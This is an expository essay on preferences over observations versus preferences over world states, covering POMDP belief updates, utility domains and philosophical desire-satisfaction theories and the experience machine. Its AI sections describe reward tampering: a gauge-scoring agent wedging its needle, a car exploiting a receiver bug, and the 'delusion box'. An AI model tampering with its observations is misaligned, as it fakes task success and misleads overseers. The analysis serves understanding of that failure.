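# Preferences about observations and preferences about the world

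## What a preference can be about

A preference ranks possible outcomes. Some preferences rank them by what a person sees, feels or believes, and others by how the world is, whether or not anyone observes it. The distinction arises when philosophers ask what makes a life go well, and when computer scientists decide what an artificial agent should try to maximise. It seldom matters in daily life, because people find out how things are by looking, and what they see is mostly accurate.

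It matters when appearances mislead. Suppose a mother wants her son to be safe on a school climbing trip, and in the evening a teacher sends her a photograph. It may show him grinning by the campfire, but date from the day before, and he may have broken his leg since. Or he is fine, and the photograph of him flat on his back under a rock face was his idea of a joke. Two possible facts and two possible appearances make four cases:

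| The boy | The picture | Ranked by whether he is safe | Ranked by whether the picture reassures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Reassuring | Higher | Higher |
| Safe | Alarming | Higher | Lower |
| Hurt | Reassuring | Lower | Higher |
| Hurt | Alarming | Lower | Lower |

A mother may prefer that her son be safe, or that the picture she sees of him be reassuring. A choice between a safe boy with an alarming picture and a hurt boy with a reassuring one can distinguish these preferences. If she chooses the safe boy, her preference is at least partly about her son. A choice between a safe boy with a reassuring picture and a hurt boy with an alarming one cannot distinguish them, because both preferences favor the first option.

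The mother may well want both her son's safety and an evening without worry. She may also want the picture to be accurate, which is a preference about how well the picture matches the boy. Even if she cares only about his safety, she can still care strongly about photographs as a means to it, because an alarming one might lead her to go up the mountain to help.

### States, observations and beliefs

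The usual formal model of such situations is the partially observable Markov decision process, which describes an agent acting on a world it cannot fully see. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques for it from operations research into artificial intelligence. Their example is a robot in an office building that sometimes rolls too far and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The model has these parts:

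- a set of world states, the ways the environment can be at a given time, including whatever no sensor registers;
- a set of actions;
- a transition rule T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a set of observations, the things the agent's sensors can deliver;
- an observation rule O(s′, a, o), the probability of receiving observation o after taking action a and landing in state s′;
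- a reward function R(s, a), which gives a number to each action in each state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The observation rule may produce the same observation from two different states, so the facts can differ even when the appearance is the same.

Over time the agent builds up a history, the full sequence of its actions and observations. From the history and the two rules it can compute a belief state, which gives a probability to every possible world state. If b is the old belief state, the new probability of state s′ after action a and observation o is

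b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b).

The agent applies the transition rule to its old probabilities, multiplies each state's resulting probability by how likely that state was to produce the latest observation, and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in a corridor of four squares. The third square is a goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A step succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. An agent that tries to move past either end stays put. At the start, the agent assigns probability one third to each ordinary square. After it steps east and does not see the goal, its probabilities are 0.1 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After it steps east again and still does not see the goal, it assigns 0.736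 to the fourth square. The two observations were identical, but the agent could learn from them because it also knew which actions it had taken.

A properly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's history that would help it estimate the current state. But as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out, a belief state cannot hold more information than the history it summarises. If a fact about the world has left no trace in the agent's actions and observations, the belief state cannot reveal it.

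### The domain of a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected number. The classical defence of this picture is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that anyone whose preferences over gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity ranks them as if by expected utility, and that only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary.

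The theorem leaves open what the outcomes are. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies the four conditions to histories of observations and actions. It builds on work by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, who applied them to sequences of world states. An agent can be perfectly rational in this sense with either kind of outcome. The function's domain is the kind of thing it scores, and there are five main candidates.

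The narrowest object of a preference is a reward signal, a number that arrives as part of the agent's observations. Much of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, works this way. So does AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of a general learning agent, which maximises its expected total discounted reward. In the model of Kaelbling and colleagues, however, the reward function scores world states and actions, and the definition does not require the agent to observe the score. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage it to do the task its designer had in mind.

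A utility function can also score observations directly, without relying on a special number among them. For example, it can give one score to a camera image with a diamond in it and another to an image without one.

A preference can also have a wider domain, the full history. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI so that the agent can maximise the expected value of any continuous utility function on its interaction histories. The discounted sum of rewards is one such function. Bowling and colleagues likewise define a goal as a preference over histories, and they stress that the definition does not refer to the environment, which only limits which histories the agent can bring about. They call a goal "subjective" when the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, and "objective" when the goal belongs to a designer,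 who may see more than the agent does. The label "objective" is a little misleading, since such a goal still ranks streams of observations, though they are the designer's rather than the agent's.

For most tasks people set, it is natural to define preferences over states of the world. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent pushes objects around a small grid, and the score is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. *Generalized Object Search* (2023) gives a practical reason for this choice, which is that a robot's goal is easier to state in terms of where things are than in terms of everything the robot has done and observed. The preference can be about something the agent cannot see. In Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the utility function refers to a variable in the environment that the agent never observes directly and has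 to infer.

The last case is a belief state, the probabilities an agent assigns to the possible states of the world. An agent that cannot see the state has to choose by averaging over the states it considers possible, so Kaelbling and colleagues define a reward for a belief state, ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). They admit that this looks odd, because the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing" that it is in a good state. They answer that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world, so the average is the true expected reward. The agent is using its belief state to estimate a reward that depends on the state of the world. A function that rewarded confidence for its own sake, however the confidence arose, would be different, and the two would diverge as soon as the agent's model was wrong or the agent could alter how it forms beliefs.

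An agent might also have preferences about its own actions, regardless of their consequences, or about its internal states. A person who refuses to lie, whatever the outcome, has a preference about actions. Human preferences often mix several of these kinds of preference.

### A tank and its gauge

An agent has to fill a water tank, and all it can see is a gauge. It has two options. Repairing the pump fills the tank with probability 0.8, and the gauge then reads correctly. Wedging the needle makes the gauge read full for certain and leaves the tank empty. Let "full" be worth 1 and "empty" 0. The expected utilities are:

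| What the agent scores | Repair the pump | Wedge the needle |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge reading | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 1 |
| The water in the tank | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 0 |

An agent that scores outcomes by the reading on a water tank's gauge wedges the needle at full, while an agent that scores them by how much water is in the tank repairs the pump. The two agents can have all the same beliefs about pumps, needles and water. The first agent knows the tank is empty, but the water level doesn't affect its score.

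Better tools would not reverse either agent's preference. If the repair works with probability p, the gauge-scoring agent prefers wedging for every p below 1 and is indifferent at p = 1. The tank-scoring agent prefers repair for every p above 0. If a mixed utility function gives the tank a weight of w and the gauge a weight of 1 − w, repair is still worth 0.8, because tank and gauge agree after a repair, while wedging is worth 1 − w. The agent therefore repairs the pump whenever w is greater than 0.2. With these numbers, a fairly small concern for the water is enough, but a less reliable repair would require a larger one.

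After a repair and a reading of "full", the agent's updated belief state gives probability 1 to a full tank. If the agent instead wedges the needle and gets the same reading, the probability is 0, because the agent remembers what it did. So an agent that uses its beliefs to estimate how much water there is will repair the pump, provided its model of the gauge is right. A utility function on histories can depend on the last reading alone or also on the action before it.

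Everitt and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The general form is the "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them.

### Aboutness, evidence and benefit

People easily confuse three things: what a preference is about, what evidence bears on whether it is met, and whether meeting it benefits anyone.

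Suppose a vandal wedges the gauge's needle at "full" overnight, though the tank is not full. In the morning, a tank-scoring agent with no reason to suspect the gauge can reasonably believe that the tank is full. Its preference is still unmet, because that preference is about the water and the gauge is only evidence. The two kinds of agent also differ in what they will do to find out more. Kaelbling and colleagues do not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most do some of each. A tank-scoring agent may find it worthwhile to lift the lid and look, if it could then try the pump again. A gauge-scoring agent gains nothing from lifting the lid unless what it sees would help it get better readings later.

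An agent's preferences can be about the world even if they show only in how it steers its observations. Discussing the work of Bowling and colleagues in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) write that because the agent only ever meets a stream of observations, its wants "must manifest in terms of steering the agent's observable experience". This is hard to dispute as a claim about how wants show themselves, but it does not collapse the distinction between preferences about observations and preferences about the world. The tank-scoring agent, for example, steers its observations towards a reading of "full" that follows a repair because of what that reading indicates about the water.

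Abel and Ho have a more interesting reason for doubt. On their account, the meaning of a goal is the order in which it ranks policies, or ways of acting. The numbers in a reward function have no meaning of their own, so two utility functions that produce the same order mean the same thing. If wedging is not an option and the agent can only repair the pump or do nothing, the gauge is always right. Scoring the gauge and scoring the tank then give the same order, which makes them the same goal on this account. They become two different goals once wedging is an option again. That seems odd in the case of the mother and her photographs, because her wish for her son's safety does not depend on whether anyone can send her a misleading picture. But the account is a fair warning about behavioural evidence. If an agent has never had, or never noticed, a way to make the gauge and the tank differ, nobody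 can tell from its behaviour alone which one it scores.

Whether fulfilling a preference benefits the person who holds it is a separate question. Philosophers who hold that a good life consists in getting what one wants usually say, as Heathwood does in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, that a desire is fulfilled if and only if the desired state of affairs occurs, whether or not the person knows of it or feels anything. In a well-known example, Derek Parfit meets a stranger with what people believe is a fatal disease, strongly wants the stranger to recover, and never sees him again. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. His desire is fulfilled because it was about the stranger's health, but Parfit finds it implausible that his own life has gone any better.

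One response Heathwood considers is that the fulfilment of a desire benefits a person only if she is aware of that fulfilment. This restricts when fulfilment is a benefit but does not change what the desire is about. It also implies that someone who is strongly averse to her spouse having an affair is not harmed by an affair she never discovers, though some philosophers think she is.

Heathwood also describes a father who wants to see As on his son's report card. Taken literally, this preference is about what the father sees, so a forged card would satisfy it. If he wants to see the As only as a sign that his son is doing well, a forged card would not give him what he wants. In the example, the son has earned his straight As, and Heathwood thinks it plausible that their arrival is good for the father even if his desire to see them was only instrumental. One can agree without knowing whether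 the father ultimately wanted to see the As or wanted his son to do well.

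## Desire satisfaction and the belief that a desire is satisfied

Philosophers use "well-being" or "welfare" for how well a life goes for the person who lives it. According to desire-satisfaction theories, that depends on whether she gets what she wants. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, states the simplest version. If a person wants a state of affairs to obtain, and it does, her desire is satisfied and she is better off for it.

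Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends a version that also covers frustrated desires and says how much each desire counts for:

- If a person desires that p, and p is the case, that is good in itself for her. If she desires that p, and p is not the case, that is bad in itself for her.
- The value of a satisfied desire equals the intensity of the desire. The value of a frustrated desire is minus its intensity.
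- The value of a life, or of part of a life, is the sum of these numbers.

A desire is satisfied if the desired thing happens, and the person does not need to feel, believe or know anything about it. For example, Lukas wants people in the 29th century to flourish. His desire is satisfied if they do, even though he has no idea whether they will.

A novelist wants her husband to be faithful (intensity 8), her book to sell (5) and her headache to go away (3). The headache has gone, and she knows the book is selling, but her husband is having an affair that she does not suspect. Her total is 5 + 3 − 8 = 0, and her trust in her husband does not affect it.

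Lukas calls his theory "unrestricted" because it counts every desire. Most philosophers would count only desires for things a person wants for their own sake. In Heathwood's example, a man wants to turn on a CD player only to hear the Pixies. If no music comes out, turning on the CD player does him no good.

### Direction of fit

Believing that p does not satisfy a desire that p. The usual explanation is that beliefs and desires have opposite "directions of fit". A belief should match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world matches it. *Direction of Fit* (2013), in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, gives the standard labels, which are mind-to-world for beliefs and world-to-mind for desires.

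The standard illustration of how belief differs from desire comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, and Sobel and Copp (2001) retell it in *Against Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire*. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists say "tea" but the basket holds coffee. The detective corrects the mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper corrects it by changing what is in the basket (Thompson 1998, *Intention*). A belief is like the detective's list, and a desire is like the shopper's.

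Philosophers disagree about how to explain the metaphor of direction of fit. *A State of Besire* (2021) describes Michael Smith's causal account, on which a belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that p is false, while a desire that p tends to persist. Others appeal to the proper aims of two kinds of reasoning, one about what is true and one about what to do. Sobel and Copp argue against using direction of fit to explain belief and desire. But the desire-satisfaction theory can do without a general account of how the two differ, because it needs only the claim that p must be true for a desire that p to be satisfied.

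Direction of fit does not determine what a desire is about, because the world that has to fit the desire includes photographs and states of mind. A mother who wants a reassuring picture of her son and a mother who wants him safe have desires with the same direction of fit, since each needs something to happen before she has what she wants.

### Strangers, dupes, the dead and the number of atoms

In the standard objection to the unrestricted theory, Parfit hopes that a sick stranger will recover, and the stranger does, but Parfit never hears about it. People usually call this man the stranger on the train, though Heathwood points out in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that the train appears only in an earlier version of the case. The recovery satisfies Parfit's desire, so the unrestricted theory implies that he is better off, in proportion to how strongly he wanted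 it. In *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) considers this reason enough to reject the theory. The case works best if Parfit is still hoping when the man is cured, because if he had forgotten the man by then, a desire theorist could say that he no longer had any desire for the cure to satisfy.

Shelly Kagan gives a similar example that doesn't involve sympathy. A man who loves prime numbers hopes that the total number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, his desire is satisfied, even though he will never find out and nothing he does or feels depends on it. Kagan finds it absurd that this would make the man's life go better.

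Thomas Nagel's case of the deceived businessman supports the opposite conclusion. In Lukas's telling, the man wants his family's love and his colleagues' respect, and believes he has both. In fact his wife is unfaithful and hates him, his children despise him, and his colleagues laugh at him behind his back, but they all hide it so well that his days are pleasant. His desires are frustrated, and many people think he is also worse off than a man whose family really loves him. The unrestricted theory implies the same. Lukas adds a case from Joel Feinberg, in which Judy spends thirty years building an institution that collapses in disgrace a month before she dies, and her friends hide the collapse from her. Hedonism, the theory that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, implies that the collapse was no loss to Judy, because it never made her feel any worse.

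On this theory, whether a desire is satisfied does not depend on what anyone knows. This is why the theory handles the businessman case well and the stranger case badly. Simply adding a knowledge condition would fix the stranger case but would probably make the theory fail in the businessman case.

Death raises a sharper version of the same problem. Parfit imagines being an exile who can never hear from his children again. He wants to have been a successful parent, but unknown to him, his children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them. If that is bad for him, Parfit argues, it must be equally bad if their lives go wrong only after he dies, since his death only guarantees that he will never know. This is a good argument against anyone who accepts that the exile's failure is bad for him but denies that events after his death can be. It won't persuade someone who thinks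 that unknown failures never make a life worse.

Another puzzle is when a dead person could be worse off. One answer is that he was worse off when he had the desire. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* objects that, on this view, people could benefit from getting things at times when they don't want them. For example, a man might long for quiet while his house is full of children, and for company once they have left. He eventually gets both, but never while he wants them, and it would be odd to tell him that he had been benefiting all along. The paper concludes that a person benefits only while she both has a desire and has what she desires, which rules out benefits after death.

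### Counting only some desires

Parfit suggests that desire theorists adopt what he calls the Success Theory, on which only desires about one's own life count. This excludes the desires about the stranger's health and the number of atoms. The businessman is still worse off, because he wants not to be a man whom everyone deceives. The exiled parent is also worse off if he fails through his own mistakes. But if an avalanche kills one of his children, this is not bad for him on the Success Theory, because his wish that the child live was about the child.

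It is hard to say which desires are about one's own life. Lukas points out that Parfit could have wanted to live in a world where the stranger recovers, which sounds like a desire about Parfit. Parfit has an answer to this kind of rewording. When he cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where someone later cut his cheek, but nothing has really happened to Confucius. In the same way, a stranger's recovery does not become an event in Parfit's life because someone can describe it as one. That seems right, but the example does not give a general way to tell which desires are about one's own life.

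Mark Overvold proposed a test that counts a desire only if the person must exist at any time when the thing desired obtains. This excludes desires about the stranger, the atoms and anything after death. It also excludes a fan's desire that her team win the championship, since the team could win even if she did not exist. Heathwood thinks the victory can plainly be good for the fan, and that seems right.

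James Griffin held that satisfying a desire benefits a person only if the desire is among that person's central aims. He accepted that a man cheated out of an inheritance he never expected is worse off even if he doesn't know it, although people sometimes associate Griffin with the view that only what we are aware of can benefit us. He restricted the desires that count because he worried that people also desire things that don't affect their lives at all. The success of a parent's life depends partly on whether his children prosper, as he wishes, but not on whether a stranger he wishes well succeeds.

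Lukas replies with another version of the story, in which Parfit makes the stranger's recovery a central aim. He offers the man some encouraging words and enrols in medical school so that he can help, but then dies. Years later the stranger remembers the words, comes out of a suicidal depression, takes his medicine and recovers. Lukas cannot see why anyone who denied that the recovery benefits Parfit in the original case would accept that it does here. Some people might, though, because in the second story Parfit's effort succeeded, and an effort that succeeds late is more plausibly part of how a life went than a hope that happens to come true.

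### Requiring awareness

Another repair requires the person to know that the desire is satisfied, without restricting which desires count. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* argues for it with a case that the Success Theory seems to get wrong. An author under a repressive regime wants nothing more than to publish his book. A friend smuggles the manuscript abroad, where it is published to great acclaim, but the author never hears of it. The desire is about his own life, so the Success Theory implies that he benefits. According to the paper, however, anyone who thinks that Parfit gains nothing from the stranger's recovery should also think that the author gains nothing from the publication. On this view, neither man benefits because neither knows that his desire was satisfied, and either would benefit if he learned the good news while he still cared.

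The requirement has two parts. A person benefits at a time from the satisfaction of her desire that p only if, at that time,

1. she is aware that p, and
2. she is aware that she desires that p.

The paper treats awareness as a conscious form of knowledge. Nobody can be aware of something false, so the desire must also be satisfied. True belief is not enough for awareness. Someone who talks herself into believing that all her wishes have come true, and happens to be right about a few, has not improved her life by doing so.

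Its most striking argument concerns a person who has excellent but misleading evidence that none of her desires are satisfied, when in fact all of them are. She is miserable every day, yet the unrestricted theory seems to imply that she could not be better off. A defender can answer that the case is close to impossible, because almost anyone in her position would have a desire not to be miserable, and that desire would be unsatisfied. But a defender who gives this answer admits that much of what makes her life bad is how it seems to her.

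The paper also argues that people who reject the requirement should accept a dollar to forget that their desires are satisfied. This argument is less convincing because people have many reasons to refuse. For example, they want to know whether their desires are satisfied, and if they forgot, they might waste years pursuing what they already have.

The awareness requirement agrees with the unrestricted theory that the contented dupe, the deceived businessman, gets no benefit from his family's love, because there is none for him to be aware of. The unrestricted theory also implies that the deception harms him, but the awareness requirement alone doesn't settle this. *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) considers a theory that treats benefit and harm alike, so that a frustrated desire harms a person only if she believes it is frustrated. On that theory, the novelist with the unfaithful husband gets 5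 for her book, 3 for her headache and nothing for her marriage, for a total of 8. She would get 0 on the unrestricted theory, and 16 if her husband were faithful and she believed it. The affair deprives her of the benefit of a faithful husband but does not count as a harm.

Lukas objects that an awareness requirement cannot explain even this loss. The businessman cannot tell real love from a good performance, so he would not be aware of real love if he had it, and would gain nothing from it. This objection sets a very high standard for awareness. People with loving families cannot rule out that their families are perfect actors either, yet we still say they know that their families love them. If such knowledge is enough for awareness, the businessman would gain from real love.

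Yu's objection is harder to answer. He imagines two businessmen who both want love and respect and have suspended judgement about whether they have them. One is loved and respected, and the other is a dupe. Since neither has a belief either way, an awareness requirement ranks their lives equally, but Yu thinks the first man's life is clearly better. An advocate of the requirement can deny that it is better, and point out that the first man is in the same position as the author whose book succeeded abroad. Someone who pities the author but envies the loved businessman needs another explanation of the difference, perhaps that other people's love is good whether or not anyone wants it, but she would then be rejecting desire-satisfaction theories.

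### When belief is enough

Heathwood (2006) keeps the belief requirement but does not require the belief to be true. On his theory, which he calls Subjective Desire Satisfactionism, it is good for a person to desire p for its own sake while believing that p, and bad for her to desire p while believing that not-p. How good or bad it is again depends on the desire's intensity. The novelist, who doesn't suspect her husband's affair, now scores 8 + 5 + 3 = 16, the same as if he were faithful. If he were faithful but a friend convinced her that he was not, she would score 0. The unrestricted theory reverses these scores, giving her 0 in the first case and 16 in the second.

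The theory deals neatly with remote desires. Parfit has no belief that the stranger has recovered, so the recovery makes no difference to his welfare. The dead have no beliefs, so nothing that happens after their deaths can change how well their lives went. A living person can still benefit from believing that others will respect her wishes about her burial. Others may also have a duty to respect those wishes, but Heathwood thinks any such duty must rest on something other than the dead person's welfare.

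Heathwood's account of pleasure gives him a further reason for the theory. He argues that to be pleased that p is to desire p for its own sake and believe that p, whether or not p is true. Al Gore, for example, was delighted for a while that he had won an election, though he had not. Heathwood also discusses an apparent counterexample. He had loved Froot Loops as a child and wanted them again, but hated them when he got a bowl. He answers that he stopped wanting the taste as soon as he had it, so he never had the desire and the belief at the same time. If this account of pleasure is right, his theory and the best form of hedonism are the same theory.

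But this view implies that the contented, deceived man is as well off as a man whose family does love him. The same would be true of someone in Robert Nozick's experience machine who believed that her desires were satisfied. Heathwood replies that such lives do rank high in welfare, and that people judge them badly because they rank low on other scales, such as dignity and achievement. For those who do not accept this, he suggests a variant in which a subjective satisfaction is worth more when the belief is true.

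Lukas thinks a desire theory fails if it implies that the businessman has nothing to gain from real love. He adds that, on this view, the people who deceive the man do not harm him and so have no reason to feel guilty. This second claim goes too far, because Heathwood's theory is only about welfare, and lying to a person can wrong him even if the lie makes his life more pleasant.

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* objects that if belief is enough, a person who wants to be better off should deceive herself whenever that is easier than getting what she wants. The paper calls the result "ersatz well-being". Heathwood could reply that people seldom aim at their own welfare as such. A novelist who wants a faithful husband has no reason, as far as that desire goes, to take a pill that makes her believe she has one. But he would still have to say that if her husband will be unfaithful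 either way, the pill would be good for her, other things equal. This is the theory's most serious problem. Saying that the deceived life lacks dignity does not solve it, because the novelist thinks she would lose a faithful husband and may not think about dignity at all.

The theories give these verdicts on the main cases:

| Case | Is the desire satisfied? | Unrestricted theory | Success Theory | Awareness requirement | Subjective satisfaction |
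|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger recovers and Parfit never hears of it | Yes | Better off | No effect | No benefit | No effect |
| The number of atoms is prime | Yes | Better off | No effect | No benefit | No effect |
| The businessman's family only pretend to love him | No | Worse off | Worse off | No benefit | Better off |
| After a parent's death, his children fail through his mistakes | No | Worse off | Worse off | No benefit | No effect |

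### Defending the unrestricted theory

Lukas thinks that Parfit is better off when the stranger recovers, which the objectors find absurd, and that people mistake a very small benefit for none. Over a lifetime a person has an enormous number of desires, most of them about her own body, work, family and friends, so satisfying a mild wish about a man she once met adds very little to her total well-being.

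Kagan argues that there cannot be even a small benefit. He says that a person is just a body and a mind, so nothing can make her better off without changing one or the other. Lukas answers that welfare is a matter of how good a life is, and that a life is not the same thing as a person. Your exact duplicate, alone in an otherwise empty universe, would have your body and mind but would have no children and would not live in the Milky Way. Lukas thinks that whether a person's desires are satisfied is also part of what her life is like. This shows that the benefit is possible, but it does not give us a reason to believe that it exists.

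Yu is sympathetic but thinks that the appeal to smallness fails if Parfit constantly meets strangers and forms a strong desire for each of them to do well. When they all do well without his knowledge, he still doesn't seem much better off, but Lukas has to say that he is. Yu's explanation is that the usual descriptions of these cases leave out a second desire, since people who want something generally also want to know whether it has happened. If Parfit's wish for the cure has strength 5 and his wish to know about it has strength 3, the unseen recovery raises his welfare by 5 − 3 = 2, which is a real gain but easy to miss. In an ordinary case, where he hears the news, his welfare would rise by 5 + 3 = 8.

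Yu concedes that this will not always work. Someone may care a great deal about whether people flourish centuries from now but only slightly about finding out. Yu's account then implies that she benefits greatly, which few people would believe.

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* finds a deeper problem by comparing two copies of Parfit in different universes. Both want the number of atoms to be prime, and both want to know whether it is, but neither ever will. The number is prime only in the first universe. With Yu's numbers, the first man scores 5 − 3 = 2 and the second −5 − 3 = −8. The gap of 10 would be the same if neither wanted to know. So the hidden desire to know can explain why the first man's life does not seem especially good, but not why the number of atoms seems to make no difference to either man.

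The paper also discusses creatures that cannot have the hidden desire. A dog wants its owner to be home, and the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog cannot want to know whether its desire is satisfied, because it has no concept of knowledge, but it seems no better off until it finds her. A decent reply for the unrestricted theory is that the dog probably wants its owner's company, which it does not have while she is hiding.

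Heathwood says in his guide to Parfit that the problem of remote desires still has "no received solution". One can still hold the unrestricted theory if one accepts that there are benefits nobody notices, which is hardest to accept for strong desires about distant things.

### What the dispute is about

On all of these theories, the stranger's recovery satisfies Parfit's desire and the affair frustrates the novelist's. The theories differ on who is better off. Under an awareness requirement, a satisfied desire benefits a person only if they are aware that it is satisfied. The requirement doesn't change what satisfies the desire, which can still be about something other than awareness.

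Even Heathwood's theory depends on this distinction between satisfaction and benefit. If the novelist wanted only to believe that her husband was faithful, her belief would satisfy her desire, and the unrestricted theory would assign it the same 8 points that Heathwood's does. The two theories differ in her case only because her desire is about her husband.

Philosophers also disagree about what exactly is good for Parfit when he benefits from getting what he wants. *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden 2018) distinguishes two answers. On the "object view", the stranger's recovery itself is good for Parfit because he wants it. On the "combo view", which Lukas holds, the good thing is the combination of Parfit's wanting the recovery and its happening. The object view allows that everything good for a person might lie outside her mind. On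 the combo view, part of every benefit is in her mind, because the desire is part of the benefit, but this doesn't mean that Parfit wanted anything to happen in his mind.

People also sometimes choose what they most want over what would benefit them most. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, describes two friends who both badly want the last slice of pizza. One of them pretends to be full, craves the slice all evening, and would make the same choice again. She did what she most wanted to do, but she would have been better off with the pizza. Heathwood takes this to show that a desire matters to welfare only if its object genuinely attracts the person, and not if she is merely disposed to bring it about. Whether or not he is right, her preference was about who got the slice.

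The novelist might similarly choose a faithful husband whom she would wrongly suspect over an unfaithful one whom she would trust. She could do so even if she accepted Heathwood's theory of welfare and so believed that the unfaithful one would be better for her.

Wanting to know, by contrast, is a desire about one's own state of mind. It can accompany a desire about the world without replacing it, and Yu suggests a way to tell how strong each is. If someone would give far more time or money to help future people flourish than to find out whether they will, her desire about those people is stronger than her desire to know.

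## The experience machine and the lifelong simulation

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known test of whether people want anything besides experiences. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, supposes that neuropsychologists can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She chooses her experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and while she is in the tank she thinks everything is really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. Nozick thinks people would refuse, and that their refusal shows something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside. In his 1989 version, the person can plug in for the rest of her life, and friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines.

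He suggests several reasons for refusing. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

Nozick then imagines further machines to supply what the first one lacks. A "transformation machine" would make a person brave or kind before she plugged in. A "result machine" would produce in the real world any result she would have produced herself. He still finds these machines disturbing, because they would be living people's lives for them. The result machine could satisfy any preference about how the world turns out, except one about who brings it about. A woman who wants her village to have a well should be content with the machine. If she wants to dig the well herself,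 she should refuse it, but her preference is still about the world, since it is about what she does there.

### What a refusal would prove

Philosophers usually aim the thought experiment at hedonism. It applies equally to any other theory on which only mental states make a life good or bad for the person who lives it, including Heathwood's theory that welfare consists in subjective satisfaction. The argument runs as follows:

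1. Life in the machine would be at least as pleasant as life outside, and would feel just as real.
2. If only experience affects welfare, life in the machine would be at least as good for the person.
3. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
4. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
5. The best explanation of why it matters to them for its own sake is that contact with reality is good in itself for a person.
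6. So experience is not all that makes a life good.

Steps 3 and 4 follow the version in Weijers and Nicholls (2018). Step 5 comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, which points out that the argument would be invalid if it moved directly from what people value to what is valuable. For example, most people value wealth, but that doesn't mean anyone who doesn't value it is mistaken.

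People also use the case to argue for a more modest claim, that some human desires are about the world. This claim needs much less support than the claim about welfare in step 6. It doesn't need step 5, because people can want things that do them no good, and it doesn't need a majority to refuse the machine. If a few people would refuse because they want to have real friends, then those people have desires about the world. Someone who would accept the machine may also have such desires. A man in constant pain might plug in for relief and be sorry to leave his daughter, because he wants her company but wants the pain to stop even more.

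Both Heathwood and a hedonist about welfare can therefore accept the claim about desire. They can say that the man wants his daughter's real company but deny that having it would be better for him than an undetectable imitation.

Nozick argues for the claim about desire with a case like that of the deceived businessman. An artist is happy only because he doesn't know that his friends and family are pretending to admire and love him. He takes pleasure in things that are not so, but Nozick writes that he wants "them to be so". Nozick does not want to rest his case on what people desire, however. He thinks a connection to reality is important whether or not anyone desires it, and that people desire it because it is important.

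This separates him from desire-satisfaction theorists, who can say that the machine is bad for most people simply because it leaves their desires unsatisfied. Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) questions the common view that the machine poses no problem for desire theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that some people want to plug in. A desire theory implies that the machine would be good for them, so anyone who thinks it would be bad even for the willing needs a different theory.

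### Asking people who are already inside

Perhaps people refuse the machine only because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which students who filled in a survey were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar. Only about 10 percent accepted a free offer to swap. In a study of electricity customers, one group had a reliable, expensive service and another had a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 percent of each group preferred the service they already had, and 6 percent preferred the other group's.

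In 1994, Adam Kolber proposed testing for the bias by asking people whether they would leave an experience machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard put versions of this question to undergraduates and published the results in 2010. In his story, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man comes to the door, explains that there has been a mistake and that the student's whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether the student would like to be unplugged. Among students told nothing about their real lives, 54 percent chose reality. The share was 13 percent among those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50 percent among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

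Each group had only about 24 students. In another version, De Brigard told students that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, and 59 percent chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith later tried a similar story on a more varied sample from two countries, and 71 percent chose to stay.

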